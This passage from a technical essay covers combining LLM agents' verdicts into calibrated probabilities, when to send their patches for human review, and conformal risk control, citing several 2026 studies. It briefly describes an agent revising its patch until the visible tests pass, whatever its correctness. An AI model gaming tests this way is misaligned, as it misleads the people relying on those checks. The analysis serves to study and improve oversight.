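Separating quality from confounders takes more data when some combinations of the two are rare. In the discrete version, the number of items sufficient to separate them grows with the inverse square of the rarest combination's frequency. If the rarest combination is good but badly formatted responses, and these make up 2% of the items instead of 10%, that number is 25 times larger. It also grows with the number of judges, so a larger panel isn't necessarily easier to correct.

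### What reweighting can't recover

Every method so far calculates its answer only from the agents' reports. If each agent gives two patches the same report, these methods assign both patches the same probability, even if one works and the other fails.

Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them. A good correction would give unanimous verdicts a probability of about 91%, instead of the near-certainty that independent judges would justify. It could also lower the probability for unanimous verdicts of "contradiction", a label the judges used too often. But among items with the same unanimous label, the verdicts cannot distinguish errors from correct answers. Kohli's attempts at better aggregation were limited in the same way.

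More information from the same models can help. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on models' internal activations to identify false claims that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kinds of data it was trained on but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. Using both models' activations worked no better than using one model's, so the improvement came from using a model's activations rather than from comparing the two models.

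### Evidence of a different kind

Running a test can expose a mistake that every reviewer missed, because the result depends on what the code does instead of how convincing it looks. Suppose the full tests are too expensive, but a cheaper suite passes 95% of working patches and 20% of failing ones. If nine reviewers with the correlation from Kohli's panel all approve a patch, the probability that it works rises from 50% to 92%. If the suite's errors are independent of the reviewers', a pass then raises that probability to 98%, while a failure lowers it to 41%.

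But tests can miss the same errors that reviewers miss. Vazhentsev and colleagues note that code can pass an incomplete test suite and still be wrong. If one agent writes both the patch and the tests, a misreading of the task can make both wrong in the same way. Tests written by another agent can omit the same unusual input that the reviewers overlooked. If an agent keeps revising its patch until the visible tests pass, nearly every patch it submits will pass them, correct or not, so a pass has a likelihood ratio close to one.

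Suppose the suite passes 20% of all failing patches but 60% of the failing patches that all nine reviewers approved. After unanimous approval, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 instead of 4.75 and raises the probability from 92% to only 95%. To find the correct ratio, the developer has to run the full tests on a sample of approved patches and measure how often the suite passes patches that fail the full tests.

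## When is the resulting probability fit to act on?

The final posterior needs its own calibration test, even if every input has passed one, because combining calibrated forecasts can produce an uncalibrated result. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) proves that, apart from trivial cases, a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and stays too close to the base rate. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a 2004 proof by Hora of a similar result for forecasts of continuous quantities. Averaging can still help when the individual forecasts are overconfident, as *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes, because the pull toward the base rate partly offsets their overconfidence. Multiplying likelihood ratios from agents that share errors instead makes the posterior too extreme.

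*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested a combined posterior on 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, half of which had ended in a finding of a violation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read each case and gave an overall probability of a violation and a separate score for every paragraph of facts. Saka then used Bayes' rule and Dempster–Shafer theory to combine the paragraph scores. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.16 for Opus's overall probability to 0.46 for the combined result, and from 0.21 to 0.46 for GPT-5.5. A plain average of the paragraph scores had an ECE of 0.16 for Opus and 0.13 for GPT-5.5.

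Saka blames the prior of 89.8%, which matched the share of violations in the training data, although only half of the test cases were violations. A prior that is too high would raise the posteriors, but in Saka's worked example the posterior fell. The formula also divided the prior out of every paragraph score, so any score below 0.898 counted as evidence against a violation. In a case about a man whose paternity claim the courts had rejected as too late, Opus scored the nine paragraphs between 0.56 and 0.97 and put the overall chance of a violation at 70%. The Bayesian combination gave 12%, but the Court found a violation. Opus's scores probably never included the 89.8% base rate. But with an even prior and 50% treated as neutral, the same nine scores would give a 99.99998% chance of a violation, because the formula treats nine paragraphs of one story as independent evidence.

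### Checks on held-out tasks

A developer can catch such failures by running the whole system on tasks with known outcomes that played no part in fitting it, then scoring the final posterior with a proper score. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, shows how the Brier score relates to the cost of decisions. Let $L$ be the cost of a wrong answer, $\hat b$ the system's posterior and $b$ the best posterior that the same evidence allows. If the system acts at the threshold where its two options cost the same, its average extra cost is at most

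$$L\sqrt{\mathrm{BS}(\hat b)-\mathrm{BS}(b)}$$

where BS is the Brier score. A low ECE offers no such limit, because it doesn't measure discrimination.

The Brier score is not very sensitive to extreme overconfidence. Suppose a panel's unanimous approvals are right 92% of the time. Reporting 92% for each approval instead of 99.995% lowers the Brier score only from 0.080 to 0.074, but it lowers the average log loss from 0.79 to 0.28. Log loss is therefore the better score for detecting overcounted evidence.

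The cases with the highest confidence need a separate check because the system will act on them without review. If 5% of tasks get a posterior above 99% and a fifth of those fail, these tasks add only about 0.01 to the ECE. The ten equal-width bins that Vazhentsev and colleagues used would also group posteriors of 0.91 and 0.99995 together. A developer should use finer bins near the top, with an edge at the threshold for action.

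Grouping the cases by how many agents agreed tests how well the system handles dependence between agents. Patches with a posterior of 90% should work 90% of the time, whether two agents or nine approved them. If the system overcounts shared evidence, the gap between its posterior and the actual success rate will tend to be largest when many agents agree.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how often four models from different developers all gave the same wrong answer. This happened on 0.4% of the MATH-500 problems and 14.3% of a sample from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The majority answer was right on 95.6% of the MATH-500 problems and 45.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Even if all four models had agreed whenever the majority was right, 24% of the unanimous answers on MMLU-Pro would have been wrong. A unanimous vote therefore justifies a posterior of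 at most 76% on MMLU-Pro, but possibly above 99% on MATH-500. The 45.8% accuracy is low for these models, so faulty grading may account for some of the errors.

A developer should repeat these checks after any change to the model, the prompt, the number of agents or the kind of task. Ding found that when at least 80% of gpt-4.1-mini's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong in 39% of cases with a plain prompt and in 28% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

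### How many error-free cases are enough?

If a system's true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so after $n$ cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$ (the "rule of three"). Supporting a claim of 99% reliability takes about 300 cases with no errors, or about 475 with one error. Supporting a claim of 99.995% would take about 60,000 cases with no errors.

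These cases must all come from the group that the claim describes. If one task in ten gets a posterior of 99% or more, finding 300 such cases takes about 3,000 labelled tasks. The developer also needs to choose the acceptance threshold using other data, because a threshold picked for giving no errors on these 300 cases will look safer than it is.

A small test can make models seem more reliable than they are. Liu's four models never all agreed on a wrong answer in 60 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, but by the rule of three this could still happen on up to 5% of such problems. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, warns that finding no harmful events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and considers how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Similarly, if the final test suite never checks for security bugs,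 300 passes are not evidence of security.

### From a probability to a decision

Suppose accepting a bad patch costs 20 times as much as a human review, and the review always finds the fault. If the patch works with probability $p$, accepting it costs as much as $20(1-p)$ reviews on average, while reviewing it costs one review. Accepting is cheaper when $p$ is above 0.95. Saka gives the general threshold as one minus the ratio of a review's cost to an error's cost.

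If the orchestrator treats the nine agreeing agents discussed earlier as independent, it computes a posterior of 0.99995. The expected loss from accepting the patch is then equivalent to a thousandth of a review, so it accepts. At the corrected posterior of 0.92, the expected loss is 1.6 reviews, so the orchestrator should review the patch instead. If it accepted 1,000 such patches, it would expect a total loss of 1 review, but the loss would be about 1,600. Reviewing every patch would take 1,000 reviews. If the corrected posterior had been 0.97, the overconfidence would not have changed the decision.

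The threshold for accepting a patch without review is lower if reviewers miss faults. If they miss half of them, reviewing a patch with a posterior of 0.92 costs an average of 1.8, which is 1 for the review plus 0.8 for missed faults. Accepting it without review costs less, an average of 1.6.

Shaikh considers handing the task to a stronger model instead. If that model succeeds with probability $q$ and the handover costs $\gamma$, the orchestrator should hand over a finished task when its probability that the first answer is correct is below $q-\gamma/L$. With the same costs and a stronger model that succeeds 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.85, so the orchestrator should keep an answer with a posterior of 0.92. This formula assumes that the stronger model is equally likely to succeed on every task. If it tends to fail on the same tasks as the first model, a handover is worth less than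 the formula implies.

### When should the orchestrator stop asking?

The value of information is how much another piece of evidence is expected to reduce the loss from the decision. It is zero if the orchestrator would do the same thing whatever the result.

The test suite described earlier passes 95% of working patches and 20% of failing ones. Suppose its errors are independent of the reviewers', and the orchestrator is 92% confident that a patch works. Without the suite, it would send the patch for review at a cost of 1. The suite has an 89% chance of passing the patch, which would raise the orchestrator's confidence to 98% and let it accept the patch at an expected cost of 0.36. If the suite fails the patch, the orchestrator still orders a review. Before counting the suite's own cost, the expected cost is therefore 0.43, so the suite is worth running if it costs less than 0.57 of a review.

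| Belief before the test | Failing patches that pass | Action after a pass | Action after a failure | Value of the test, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 20% | Accept | Review | 0.57 |
| 0.92 | 60%, because of errors shared with the reviewers | Review | Review | 0 |
| 0.99995 | 20% | Accept | Accept | 0 |

In the middle row, a pass raises the belief only to 94.8%, just below the threshold. In the last row, even a failure leaves the belief at 99.9%, so an orchestrator that overcounts its evidence calculates no benefit from running a test that could have exposed the mistake.

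For discussions between agents, Papamarkou and colleagues suggest a simpler rule: stop once the belief in one answer exceeds a chosen threshold. If the likelihoods are correct, stopping this way does not bias the posterior. If the orchestrator overcounts evidence, however, it stops too early. Suppose each agent's approval has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the prior is 50%. An orchestrator that treats the agents as independent reaches 96% after three approvals and accepts the patch. If the agents are as correlated as Kohli's nine judges, the correct posterior is 86%, and the expected loss from accepting is equivalent to 2.7 reviews. No number of approvals from such agents could raise the correct posterior above about 94%, so an orchestrator that allowed for the correlation would never reach the 95% threshold and would ask for a review.

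A developer who compared these two orchestrators by number of queries and final confidence would choose the one that overcounts, because it reached its target in three queries without needing a human. Measuring how many accepted patches worked would reveal the problem. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend that benchmarks score stopping decisions together with their costs, report how well calibrated the beliefs are, and include sources of evidence that depend on each other.

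They also acknowledge that an exact value of information is often impractical to compute, because it requires considering every possible sequence of future queries. They suggest looking one step ahead instead, which can miss evidence that is useful only in combination. In the middle row of the table, one pass is not enough to justify acceptance, so someone looking only one step ahead would not run even the first suite. But passes from two such suites would raise the belief to nearly 97% if the suites were conditionally independent of each other.

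Shaikh simulated an agent that could hand its task to a stronger model at any of 40 steps. Under a rule that compared handing over immediately with finishing the task alone, the agent handed over 62% of tasks at the first step, and 93.4% of final answers were right. Under a rule that allowed for handing over later, 96.0% were right, at a lower cost. But when Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks produce the same signals as successful ones, accuracy under a Bayesian rule fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent handed over fewer tasks (37% instead of 47%) even though it needed more help.

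In another of Shaikh's simulations, the orchestrator treated correlated signals as independent and still did slightly better than a simple fixed rule. The correlation was 0.6 between neighbouring steps and faded with distance, so 40 signals carried about as much evidence as 10 independent ones, and more signals would have kept adding evidence. When agents share errors, the total evidence they can provide reaches a ceiling, so overcounting it can do much more harm.

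Letting the agent decide when to stop doesn't seem to be a good alternative. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that tool-using agents rarely acted on their own judgments of whether the evidence was useful. When the prompt stated the price of a query, a model answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. Its success rate was still comparable to that of an externally enforced stopping rule, so a benchmark that measured only success would have missed the problem.

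### Alternatives to the Bayesian layer

A classifier trained on all the signals at once can learn how they overlap, which separate likelihood ratios can't capture. In tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, logistic regression was better calibrated than unscaled Bayesian fusion but needed more labels and transferred poorly to new models. Such a classifier also needs training examples in which the signals occur together. An orchestrator can instead combine separate observation models for whichever agents it queries, but it then risks counting the same evidence more than once.

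Shaikh distinguishes a classifier that predicts success from one trained to choose the action directly. If the price of a review doubles, the success predictor needs only a new threshold, but the action classifier has to be retrained. Shaikh expects learned predictors of success to replace explicit Bayesian updates in practice, and the decision rule to stay. The decision calculations in this section work with any calibrated probability, however the system produced it.

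A simpler alternative is to have a strong model read all the evidence and give its own probability. This beat explicit updating in Murphy's forecasting test, and GPT-5.5 did better on its own in Saka's, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78 for the combination. But the language-model judge that Vazhentsev and colleagues tried on long software tasks ranked the runs no better than chance. Papamarkou and colleagues accept that prompting works well for short, low-stakes tasks and that there is little evidence that an explicit Bayesian layer is needed to do better. They argue that the layer matters more as tasks get longer, mistakes become more serious and sources become more correlated. That is plausible, but correlated sources also make the layer's posterior hardest to get right.

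A third approach, conformal risk control, doesn't need a correct posterior. The developer scores each labelled case and looks for a threshold above which the error rate is low enough, with an allowance for chance. The system then answers only the cases that score above the threshold. The guarantee on the error rate holds for any score, even a badly calibrated one, as long as future cases come from the same population as the labelled ones.

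A poor agent will still have to leave many cases unanswered. Let $\mu$ be the error rate if the system answered everything, $\alpha$ the highest acceptable error rate among its answers, and $p$ the share of cases it answers. The answered cases contribute at most $\alpha p$ to the overall error rate and the others at most $1-p$, so

$$\mu\le\alpha p+(1-p),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad 1-p\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

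Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this limit to check whether a target error rate is realistic. If an agent's patches work 35% of the time and the target error rate is 5%, the system must hold back at least 63% of the patches, even if its score separates good patches from bad ones perfectly. A better score can only bring the system closer to this limit.

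Kotte tested six open models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. With strict error targets, the simplest statistical bound certified 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, and the best certified 80. When Kotte moved a threshold from one dataset to another where the model's overall error rate was above the target, the system's error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor given every correct answer certified none of the 16.

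The guarantee also covers only the average over all answered cases. Saka added a conformal step to a version of the court system and tested it on 1,000 cases. At a 95% accuracy target, the system decided 14% of the cases itself and was right on 96.8% of those, compared with the 89.8% it could have achieved by always predicting a violation. But for the rarer cases with no violation, it exceeded the permitted error rate in 46% of random splits, because each split contained too few such cases.

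Conformal methods can use the Bayesian posterior as their score, so a developer can use both. Saka's results make it less clear whether the combination helps. On the balanced sample, adding Bayesian updating and a related method to Opus reduced the errors that escaped review from 7.3% of all cases to 4.7%. But the system also decided only 21% of cases by itself, down from 51%, and about 22% of those decisions were wrong, compared with 14% for Opus alone. Fewer errors escaped because the system sent more cases to humans, not because it was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

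### Does the layer only move the problem?

The most basic objection is still the one Papamarkou and colleagues raise against their own proposal, that it only moves the hard problem into the observation model. They reply that the system can learn this model from past outcomes, and they suggest tempering to limit the influence of any source that is unreliable or repeats the others.

Moving the problem makes part of it easier. Developers can use logs to measure how often an agent reports 90% confidence about patches that fail, and Vazhentsev and colleagues got useful rankings from as few as 30 to 50 labelled runs. Moving the problem helps less with dependence between agents, because choosing how much to temper a panel's evidence requires labelled tasks on which those agents worked together, and Vazhentsev and colleagues tested only single agents. For code, a developer can collect the missing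 labels by running the full tests on a random sample of the patches the panel approved.

When a panel debates policy, the outcomes needed for any of these checks on its posterior may never arrive. In that case, the orchestrator could still use the posterior to choose which agent to ask next, since a poor choice would waste only one query. But it would have no basis for accepting the panel's answer just because the posterior had reached 95%.
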